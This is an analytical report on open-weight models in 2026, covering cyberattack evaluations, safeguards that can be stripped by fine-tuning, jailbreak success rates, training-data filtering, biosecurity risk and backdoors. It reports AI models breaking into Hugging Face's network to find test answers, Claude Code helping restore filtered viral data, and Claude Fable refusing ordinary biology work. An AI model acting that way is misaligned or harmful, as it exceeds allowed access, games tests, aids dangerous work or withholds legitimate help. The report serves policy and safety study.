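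The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has up to 100 million tokens to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It must explore the network, exploit a web application, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. Later it must tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally copy out the data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half of the work.

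| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model for hacking since its release in June. K3 beat it on both tests but was far behind the American models, much further than its general test scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* is the source for the American ExploitBench score and GLM-5.2's failure to reach code execution.

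K3 completed all of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. From K3's single success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. K3 was not unusual among open-weight models in this respect. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

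### What the tests leave out

The simulated company in The Last Ones had no security staff and no defensive software. K3 was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real network, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. These conditions make the test easier than an attack on a well-run company. They are more realistic for the many small organisations that also have no security staff and run old software with known holes.

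ExploitBench, by contrast, understates what K3 could do. Google works hard to secure Chrome, and a model that fails against V8 may still succeed against the neglected software in a router or a hospital's booking system. The test also doesn't measure how well K3 finds new flaws, because it supplies the flaws to exploit.

The testers may also have underestimated K3. AISI acknowledged that its July study of other open-weight models probably understated their abilities slightly, because it had not tuned the tools and instructions to each model. K3 uses many tokens per task, so a fixed token limit could lower its scores more than most models'. But only a very large correction would close the gap between 32% and 76% on ExploitBench.

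To compare K3 with American models, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards and measured the most those models could do. That is the right way to compare abilities, but a criminal with an ordinary account can't use Claude or GPT without those safeguards. The criminal would be choosing between K3, which attempts everything, and a more capable model that blocks much of the work and may report the user. K3 could therefore be more useful to an attacker, even though it is clearly less capable at hacking.

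### What 0 of 41 and 1 of 10 can show

With so few attempts, luck could account for some of these results, but it can't explain the gap between K3 and the strongest American models. Suppose that K3 has the same chance *p* of achieving code execution on every flaw of this kind. Its chance of failing 41 times in a row is then (1 − *p*)^41. If *p* were 8.6%, that would happen only 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 8.6%. Even the top of that range is far below the 49% that the strongest American models averaged.

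One success in ten is much less informative, because K3 might complete the attack anywhere from once in 400 attempts to almost every other time. The lower limit is the success rate at which K3 would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Solving 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.025 gives 0.25%. The upper limit is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once. Solving (1 − *p*)^10 + 10*p*(1 − *p*)^9 = 0.025 gives 44.5%.

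The same calculation gives a range of about 26% to 88% for the model that succeeded six times in ten, and this overlaps with K3's range. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 6% of such comparisons. The average number of steps distinguishes the models better because it also uses information from the failed attempts.

These ranges also rely on the attempts being independent and equally difficult. The 41 flaws are all in one program and certainly differ in difficulty, so the 8.6% is at best an estimate of K3's chances against similar flaws in V8, not against software in general.

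An attacker can try more than once, so even a low success rate matters. If K3's true rate on The Last Ones were 10%, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 attempts would give a 90% chance. AISI estimated that a full-length run on this network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the victim and make the next one fail too, but a criminal who doesn't care which company pays the ransom can attack a different one.

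### Stronger open models arrived within weeks

K3 was the best open-weight model for hacking for only about a month. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench it trailed only those two among the models in Z.ai's comparison. Z.ai considered the model too capable to release immediately, so it held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. In September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyber work.

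That makes K3's poor result look more like a gap in its training than a limit on open models. The Decoder suggested that K3 had learned largely from Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's filters would have removed advanced hacking. That may be right, but nobody has tested it, and K3 would have done just as badly if Moonshot had not trained it for hacking.

The most striking demonstration of GLM-5.3's ability concerns the "patch gap", the time between when developers publish a fix and when users receive it. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix before it ships and work out which flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each new version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built a web page that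 read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything except opening the page.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took under two days, with the fastest taking 12 hours. To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 had to combine the published flaw with a second, undisclosed one, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

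Ament and colleagues meant their setup to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but it seems to have taken more resources than such a hacker would have. They spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. An amateur would struggle to build that environment, though a criminal group could build it once and reuse it. They spent about the same amount again on Google Chrome without success. They don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

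Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, was much better at hacking than K3, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks. UK AISI again disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5, which dates from June, but ran K3.1 Pro as released. K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

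Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for each network:

| Network | Conditions | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside; antivirus on every machine; basic security measures | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no password; updated machines; one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
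| Zero Energy | No planted route and no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These networks address part of the criticism of The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro worked around real-time antivirus software, and in one attempt, which cost about $42, it got in from outside. But the networks still had no active defenders, no penalty for raising alarms and no cloud services. Ten or twelve attempts are also too few to reveal modest differences between the two models, and zero successes in twelve is compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Still, the failures on Zero Energy fit the view that ordinary security measures help a great deal against open-weight models. They help less against the newest closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run.

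### How far behind open models are in hacking

Hacking test results, like those for general ability, can be expressed as the number of months by which one model trails another. In July UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on 70 short tasks that ranged from beginner to expert level. On simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI put more weight on the short tasks because it had many more of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also describes the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6.

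Epoch AI combines results from several hacking tests into one index. On 16 October, a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on this index and was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
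| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 4½ |

The estimates come from different tests, so the rise in October and the fall in December needn't reflect real changes. But they are similar enough to conclude that open-weight models in 2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. In December, UK AISI thought the gap had stayed broadly the same since July, while both kinds of model had become more capable. Closed models improved unusually fast in the spring of 2026, and open ones had matched much of that improvement by the autumn. UK AISI expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models during 2027.

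### Whether open models help defenders as much as attackers

Bedor and the signatories of the industry letter expect restrictions on open models to hurt defenders more than attackers. In Bedor's words, "limiting tools for responsible actors only serves attackers".

Software gives defenders one large advantage. When a developer fixes a flaw, every user can install the repair, and the flaw becomes much less useful to attackers. Thousands of programmers using a strong model could find and fix the easy flaws in widely used software. Z.ai defended GLM-5.3 on these grounds. Reuters' Baptista and Chen report its view that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. Some security firms already found open models good enough for this work. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would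 recommend for nearly frontier-level security work (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

The best real example on the defenders' side is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which readers of Bedor's post had already brought up. The company described it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on the day Moonshot announced K3. The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then stole passwords and access keys and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in.

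The staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first gave the records to leading closed models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company.

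According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI revealed a few days later that the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which had been looking for the answers to their test. The episode suggests that hacking skills from simulated networks carry over to real ones, at least for models stronger than K3, because these two got far into the network of a company that had working defences.

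People who favour open weights often cite this case, and it supports part of their argument. Hugging Face needed a model that would read malicious code without objecting and that it could run privately. It did not need one that could write the best exploits, and GLM-5.2 is weaker than K3. Closed companies could meet some of the need by giving known security teams fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic already let organisations register for their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But registering during an attack would be awkward, and customers would still have to send their secrets to somebody else's servers. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a private model ready in advance, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

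### Whether a few months are enough

Lambert, who wanted the best models to stay closed for some months, calls the delay between closed and open models a "natural buffer". Defenders get the best tools first and can fix the flaws those tools find before everyone else has them. He warns that three, six or nine months is "still a very short timeline", and that heavy restrictions might lead people to think they no longer need to prepare.

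Anthropic tried to use the buffer in this way through Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers now have similar models. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. They conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, although they grant that it can also help defenders. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's tests support their high opinion of the model's abilities.

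Finding a flaw only helps once someone has written a fix and users have installed it. The Firefox experiment complicates Lambert's argument, because attackers can learn where to look from every published fix. Anthropic had shown earlier that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. By October, an open-weight model could attack Firefox in this way too. Discovering thousands of flaws at once could therefore increase the risk for anyone who is slow to update.

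Software makers can respond. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release. Browsers that update themselves can keep up with this pace, but factory controllers and hospital scanners often can't, because their owners have to schedule downtime or wait for a manufacturer that has lost interest in the product. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

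The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Bedor and the letter make. Open models help defenders whom closed companies refuse or don't know, and banning their use in America would take them away from those defenders while foreign criminals kept them. But Bedor's "only" is wrong about the decision to publish a model, because attackers don't have the weights before release either. By the time a model is released, most large defenders have something better through programmes like Glasswing, so the release most helps people outside those programmes, including both small security teams and criminals. The defenders among them have the advantage where software makers fix flaws quickly and users install the fixes. Elsewhere, attackers probably have the advantage for as long as the unpatched software stays in use.

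### What criminals have done with open-weight models

Criminals were interested in these models before K3 appeared. In June, Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions. Some had gotten the model itself to explain how to bypass them. Travis Lanham, a founder of the security company Armadin, said that GLM-5.2 could help intruders adapt to each victim's network as an elite human attacker would. Neither man described an attack in which criminals had used the model.

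In both documented cases that Saxe cites, an extortion campaign and an espionage operation, the attackers used Claude. The cases show that safeguards and monitoring on a closed model don't stop every attacker, which counts against the strongest claims for keeping weights private. They don't show much about which models criminals prefer, because Anthropic found those attackers by examining its own records, while Moonshot has no such records for copies of K3 on other people's machines. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of its intruder's actions and still could not tell which model had produced them until OpenAI came forward. An attack with K3 could easily look like any other, so a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that criminals aren't using it.

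## Removable safeguards and the fear of biological weapons

Companies that run closed models protect them with several layers of safeguards, including trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and the power to withdraw access, so a dangerous request that gets past one layer may still fail at the next. Some also keep dangerous material out of the training data. Publishing the weights removes some of these layers and weakens others. The loss matters most in biology, where critics of open weights fear the worst outcome.

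### Which safeguards survive release

Kimi K3 was trained to refuse some requests, and because this training is part of the weights, anyone who downloads the model gets it too. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the published weights on an outside host and found that the model refused 86.5% of plainly unsafe requests and only 4% of harmless ones. K3 resisted a standard set of attempts to coax out harmful answers about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o did.

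This seems to conflict with K3's willingness to attempt every hacking task that government testers gave it. The wording of the requests may explain the difference, as it did when CAISI tested GLM-5.2. That model refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that looked like ordinary technical work, so refusals of this kind mainly stop people who reveal their intent.

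Fine-tuning can remove even those refusals. Late in training, after a model has learned most of what it knows, its developer teaches it to refuse. This doesn't delete what the model knows, so a little further training can undo the refusals and make the knowledge available again. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but most of their methods fail after hostile fine-tuning has made a few dozen small adjustments to the weights.

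CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals in place, so it treats the results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model. Fine-tuning a model as large as K3 takes more hardware than running it, which rules out most amateurs. But only one capable person needs to do it, because they can publish the modified copy for everyone else.

Filters are separate programs that a provider runs alongside the model, and they don't come with the weights. Agarwal's audit included 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could be useful for weapons. Moonshot's own service returned blank answers to 93.1% of them, which Agarwal attributes to a filter. The same model answered the questions when Agarwal reached it through Together, a company that hosts the published weights without that filter. Anthropic's filter blocked 757 of the questions, nearly 60%, when Agarwal put them to Claude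 Sonnet 4.6.

Moonshot's filter was also crude. It seems to have returned blank responses to most of the harmless requests in another part of the audit. Other hosts have little reason to add a strict filter, because annoyed customers could switch to a host without one.

For comparison, Agarwal's audit also sent the biology questions to an OpenAI model on 6 August. Two days later, OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use". OpenAI had hardly interfered with the answers until then, so a malicious user would have had two days to collect them, and the person it caught was a safety researcher. But its account monitoring did detect the questions, which nobody would have noticed if they had gone to a copy of K3 on a private server.

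A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the power to withdraw it. If Anthropic finds a dangerous ability in Claude a month after release, it can tighten its filters that day or take the model offline. The Hacker News user adahn pointed out that this control also makes it easier to contain an AI agent that is doing harm on its own. Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, but existing copies would keep working, and anyone who had one could copy it again. Governments could order hosting companies to drop K3. That would limit its use somewhat because K3 needs expensive hardware, but it wouldn't affect private servers or hosts in other countries.

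The permanence of a release matters most when the developer has misjudged what the model can do. Testers can't prove that a model is unable to do something, because better tools or instructions may bring out abilities that they missed. If the model is closed, the developer can act once somebody discovers the mistake, but an open-weight model remains available as it was released for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

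The danger from a released model can still shrink over time, as hacking risks do when people install fixes for the flaws the model can exploit. Biology has less of this protection. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would remain just as useful for that purpose years later, unless vaccines, treatments or controls on laboratory supplies had improved.

### Keeping dangerous material out of training

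Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most promising protection for an open-weight model because it limits what the model knows. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data, more computing power and some idea of what to teach.

This only works if the material is missing from the start. "Unlearning" methods try to make a finished model forget a subject, but they tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) proposes preparing a model before release so that it resists learning a forbidden subject later, and calls this problem largely unexplored.

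Developers usually remove material by filtering it out before training. This has a commercial drawback, because virologists who develop vaccines want a model that knows virology, and a developer that filters the subject out would have to train a second model for them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid training a second model. AE Studio, a technology company, did the research in collaboration with Anthropic.

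Their method, called GRAM, gives the model a small removable compartment, or module, for each sensitive subject. In each layer of the network, the output is a sum:

*m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the input to the layer, *E*₁ is the large general part, and *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on are the modules for virology, cybersecurity and other subjects. Each *m* is 1 if its part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and the general part is always on. When the training text is about virology, the general part and the virology module both help predict the next word, but training mainly adjusts the module. Most of what the model learns about virology is therefore stored in the module, which the developer can delete afterwards.

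The separation is not complete. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues let training adjust the general part about half the time, although *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, describes that part as frozen while the model reads sensitive text. Adjusting it more often makes the full model better at the sensitive subject but leaves more of that knowledge behind when the developer deletes the module.

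They measured how much of a removed subject remained by comparing each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 on a subject means that the model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The ideal score for a removed subject would be 0. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, and a GRAM model with its deadline module deleted scored 0.61. Both models had learned most of what they needed from other stories. The same problem could arise with virology, much of which a model can learn from medicine and ordinary cell biology.

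In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from a subject they had removed. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, and much better than unlearning. It also did better than filtering when only some of the sensitive text had labels, which is closer to real conditions because nobody can find every dangerous page in trillions of words.

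The attack was weak. The attacker used roughly an eightieth of the data from which the full model had learned each subject, which was about 40 million tokens. Roland and colleagues say that an attacker with much more data or computing power should expect to recover part of the ability, even from a model trained on filtered data.

It is also uncertain whether the results apply to a model as large as K3, which has 560 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study (5 billion). Removing the sensitive data made more difference in larger models, when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same size. But Anthropic warns in its technical post on the research that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker. The study also measured how well the models predict text, which is only loosely related to how much they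 could help somebody in a laboratory.

Someone has already restored missing data outside these experiments. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that works with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how a person with no expertise in biology restored that kind of data in a weekend by fine-tuning the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, helped with the work and never refused.

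The case counts against both sides of the dispute over open weights, because filtering did not protect a published model once somebody had the missing data, and the safeguards on a closed model did not stop it from helping. Filtering may still be useful for a model like K3. The missing sequences were easy to identify as a group, whereas someone trying to restore weapons knowledge to a language model would have to know which texts to look for. Even after undoing a filter, they would still be far from making a weapon.

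Filtering also can't stop users from supplying the missing information themselves. K3 can read roughly 750,000 words at once, so someone who already has the relevant papers can give them to it. Filtering therefore protects better against people who don't know where to begin than against people who already have expertise and sources. It is still worth having for mass-casualty weapons, because many more people don't know where to begin.

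### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried data removal on a very large model three months after K3. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) says Moonshot removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data but kept general programming material. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on AI tools for making malware and finding vulnerabilities the week before, so Moonshot may also have had legal reasons to be careful.

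Unusually, the company published a comparison with an otherwise similar version trained without the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which the model receives a program's source code, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and the finished program with its usual protections on. It has three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. The flaws are in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use.

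| Model | Flaws exploited on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for K3 and DeepSeek. K3.1 Pro gained 48 points over K3 and would have gained 57 without the cuts, so the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

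Allowing three attempts makes the effect look a little smaller than it was. The share of flaws that the model failed to exploit doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. A drop of that size might slow an attacker but would not stop one who can easily try again.

One likely reason the cuts did so little is that Moonshot made them late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking was still there. According to Maier, Moonshot removed security material from the later training text and from the practice tasks. K3.1 Pro therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer filtered all the training data from the beginning.

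The other reason is that hacking is hard to separate from programming. Zvi had remarked that K3 seemed oddly weak at hacking for such a good programmer, since the two are largely the same skill. A model that can trace and fix an obscure bug has most of what it needs to exploit it. Moonshot could not remove K3's hacking ability without damaging its programming ability, which is the main thing customers pay for.

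Moonshot's rule about the frontier also sets no fixed limit. Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro with closed models that have been public for at least three months, so the level it considers safe to publish will rise whenever those models improve. Under the rule, Moonshot won't be the first to release a dangerous ability, but it can make that ability permanently available a few months later. Even so, Moonshot has disclosed more of its reasoning than most developers do, and Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, for the same comparison.

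Filtering may work better in biology than it did here. Few programmers, accountants or lawyers would notice if a model knew nothing about how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer could lose little by removing the most specialised material. Medical and pharmaceutical customers would notice more. It is still unknown how cleanly that material can be separated from ordinary biology, and Anthropic acknowledges that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to separate by any method.

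### Why biology is the hard case

Dario Amodei used biology as his example against the industry letter. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed and distributed COVID-19 vaccines. The programme was exceptionally fast by medical standards, but a very large number of people died before the vaccines reached them.

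A software fix can reach most users within days. Defenders against a new disease have to identify it, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug and persuade people to take it. AI could speed up the first steps, but trials and manufacturing would still take time. So even if attackers and defenders had equally good models, attackers could have a long head start.

Anthropic's researchers have given two further reasons to worry about biology. Unlike most weapons, an infectious disease can spread far beyond its original target. The falling cost of laboratory supplies and equipment has also weakened practical obstacles that used to protect the public. If materials are easier to get, expertise becomes a more important barrier, and a language model might supply that expertise.

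Amodei presents this as a worry about future models, not as a finding about K3, and he wants testing before release to settle it. The argument also depends on how much a model's advice helps. Laboratory work involves practical skills that people usually learn from colleagues and from failed experiments. If a lack of those skills stops most would-be attackers, a model that only gives better answers in writing won't change much. A model that can work out from a photograph why an experiment failed might make more of a difference.

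Bedor's post does not answer the biological argument. His claim that limiting tools only helps attackers assumes that defenders can use the same tools in time, which Amodei disputes. His other main argument, that nobody can stop open models, does not answer the biological argument either. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro without a ban, and developers of open models could do the same with dangerous biology.

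### What tests show about open models and biology

When K3 came out, Zvi found no sign of safeguards against misuse and quoted a report that its protections in biology were "non-existent". He noticed that nobody was showing off K3's abilities in biology or complaining about refusals. Agarwal's audit suggests that by August Moonshot's own service filtered biology questions. Early users may have missed the filter, or Moonshot may have added it after launch. It did not affect anyone who used the published weights elsewhere.

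Those weights contain a good deal of relevant knowledge. Agarwal found that K3 correctly answered 88.9% of the biology questions, which come from a test called WMDP, compared with 86.7% for DeepSeek V4-Pro and 85.0% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4 had already scored 81.6% in 2024, so the test no longer separates weak models from strong ones. For years, millions of people have used models that score nearly as high as K3, and its small lead over them is weak evidence that it is more dangerous.

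Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4%, about what it would get by guessing among four options, mostly because Anthropic's filter blocked so many questions. Claude answered 65.1% of the remaining questions correctly, so its overall score is a poor measure of what it knows.

WMDP also tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while someone in a laboratory has to solve problems as they come up. Agarwal did not include VCT, a test of difficult virology problems that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes as much more informative. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialities.

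K3's most impressive biology result was on GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgement in computational biology. Models work through long analyses of biological data that have no obvious right approach. Zvi reports that K3 beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, and that no earlier open-weight model had come close. Nobody had tested Claude Mythos on it, and Claude Fable refused most of the tasks.

K3's high score shows that it can do useful scientific work, which most people would use for good purposes. The test doesn't measure whether the model can guide someone through laboratory work or knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But although K3 was far behind closed models in hacking, it wasn't similarly weak on this biology test.

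Anthropic's safeguards caused Fable to refuse ordinary computational biology work, which makes K3 more attractive to honest researchers as well as dishonest ones.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards directly. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. The test shows that GLM-5.2 has weaker protections in biology than the American models, but it doesn't show how useful the answers are, because CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave. A confident, detailed and wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards, even though it might hinder an attacker more than help.

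None of these tests measures the danger directly. A direct test would compare how well people with little training perform relevant but harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. The joint British and American assessment of K3 did not cover biology. Zvi thought the lack of standard biology testing for open models needed fixing. The gap is odd, because a mistaken release could do the most harm in biology and would be hardest to correct there.

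The evidence shows that K3 contains a lot of biological knowledge, can do demanding analysis, and has no filters when someone runs the weights privately. Nobody has shown whether it would make a biological attack much more likely to succeed.

### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, takes the danger seriously but thinks society can wait to act. He argues that politicians hate to prepare for disasters but react eagerly once they happen, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He therefore thinks people worried about AI should save their influence for dangers that could not be stopped if people waited for the first warning. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI as one of these dangers, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win, but he does not count the misuse of open-weight models.

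He argues that bioterrorists have mostly been ineffective. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by groups other than states, the median number of deaths is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't spread from person to person. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing that would have killed one person would then kill two, and the government would panic and impose sweeping bans long before anyone could wipe out a town.

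Alexander concedes that the warning might not come, because bioterrorism is so rare and AI is improving so fast that there might be no attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. But he argues that better tools would probably also make attacks more frequent, and that damage from hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention.

In a simple model, the chance of a warning depends heavily on how often attacks happen. If they happen at random with an average of *r* per year, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Suppose that AI takes one year to go from doubling an attacker's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance that no warning comes in that year is less than 1% with five AI-assisted attacks a year, 37% with one a year, and 82% with one every five years. Nobody knows the real rate, but for attacks that people would notice and connect with AI,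 it is probably closer to the low end of this range.

A government will only react to the danger of open-weight models if it learns that one was involved in an attack, which may be hard to establish. Investigators could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for a suspect's conversations. But if the suspect ran a model on their own machine, investigators would have to find the machine, and the suspect might have deleted the records.

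Alexander also assumes that a ban after the first attack would work. A ban could stop future releases, but it couldn't recall models already downloaded. His argument is sound if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, because the models available before the ban would still be fairly weak. On Moonshot's hacking test, however, the scores of its published models rose from 33% to 81% in about three months. If biological ability rose that quickly, the model used in the first attack might already be able to cause a catastrophe, and everyone who wanted it would already have downloaded it.

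Zvi expects that kind of pattern in biology, where "plausibly not much happens until suddenly quite a lot happens". He does not explain why, but the pattern fits a task with many steps. Someone who fails at any step ends up with nothing, so better advice may make no visible difference until it covers the last missing step.

Alexander's low figures for past attacks are less reassuring for the same reason. People fear the rare attacker who succeeds, and the median describes only a typical one. His argument is much stronger for hacking, where attacks happen every day, the damage builds up in public view, and software makers can repair most of it. In biology, waiting for a warning is risky because whether one comes in time depends on how often people attack and how fast open models improve. A government that waited too long could not take the weights back.

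## Propaganda and hidden behaviour in Chinese models

People who distrust Chinese models worry about political slant and backdoors, which require different evidence. A slanted model repeats the Chinese government's version of events or avoids subjects the government would rather not discuss, and anyone can measure this by asking it questions. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour planted in the weights that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so passing ordinary tests is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

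Bedor accepts that Chinese models will probably have a pro-China slant, but he relies on retraining to remove it and on open inspection to find any backdoors.

Slant was a small part of the K3 dispute. Two weeks after the announcement, Wang (2026) complained in *The Global Danger of China's State-Controlled AI Models* that people were arguing about economic competition and national security and paying far less attention to the information environment.

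### How slant gets into a model

A model gets some of its views from its training text, which includes a lot of state propaganda. Researchers writing in Nature identified more than three million Chinese-language propaganda documents in training data, according to Fortune (2026). American models are trained on the same web and show the effect too, although nothing in the research suggests that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. The researchers compare the result to a covert information operation, because a reader can't see that a model's opinion came from a government.

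Developers add more slant in later training, when they teach a model how to answer. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 forbid public AI services from generating content that incites subversion of state power, among other things. The rules exempt work that doesn't serve the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found nothing in the rules about publishing weights. But if a company publishes the same model it trained for its Chinese customers, the weights include any changes it made to satisfy the censors.

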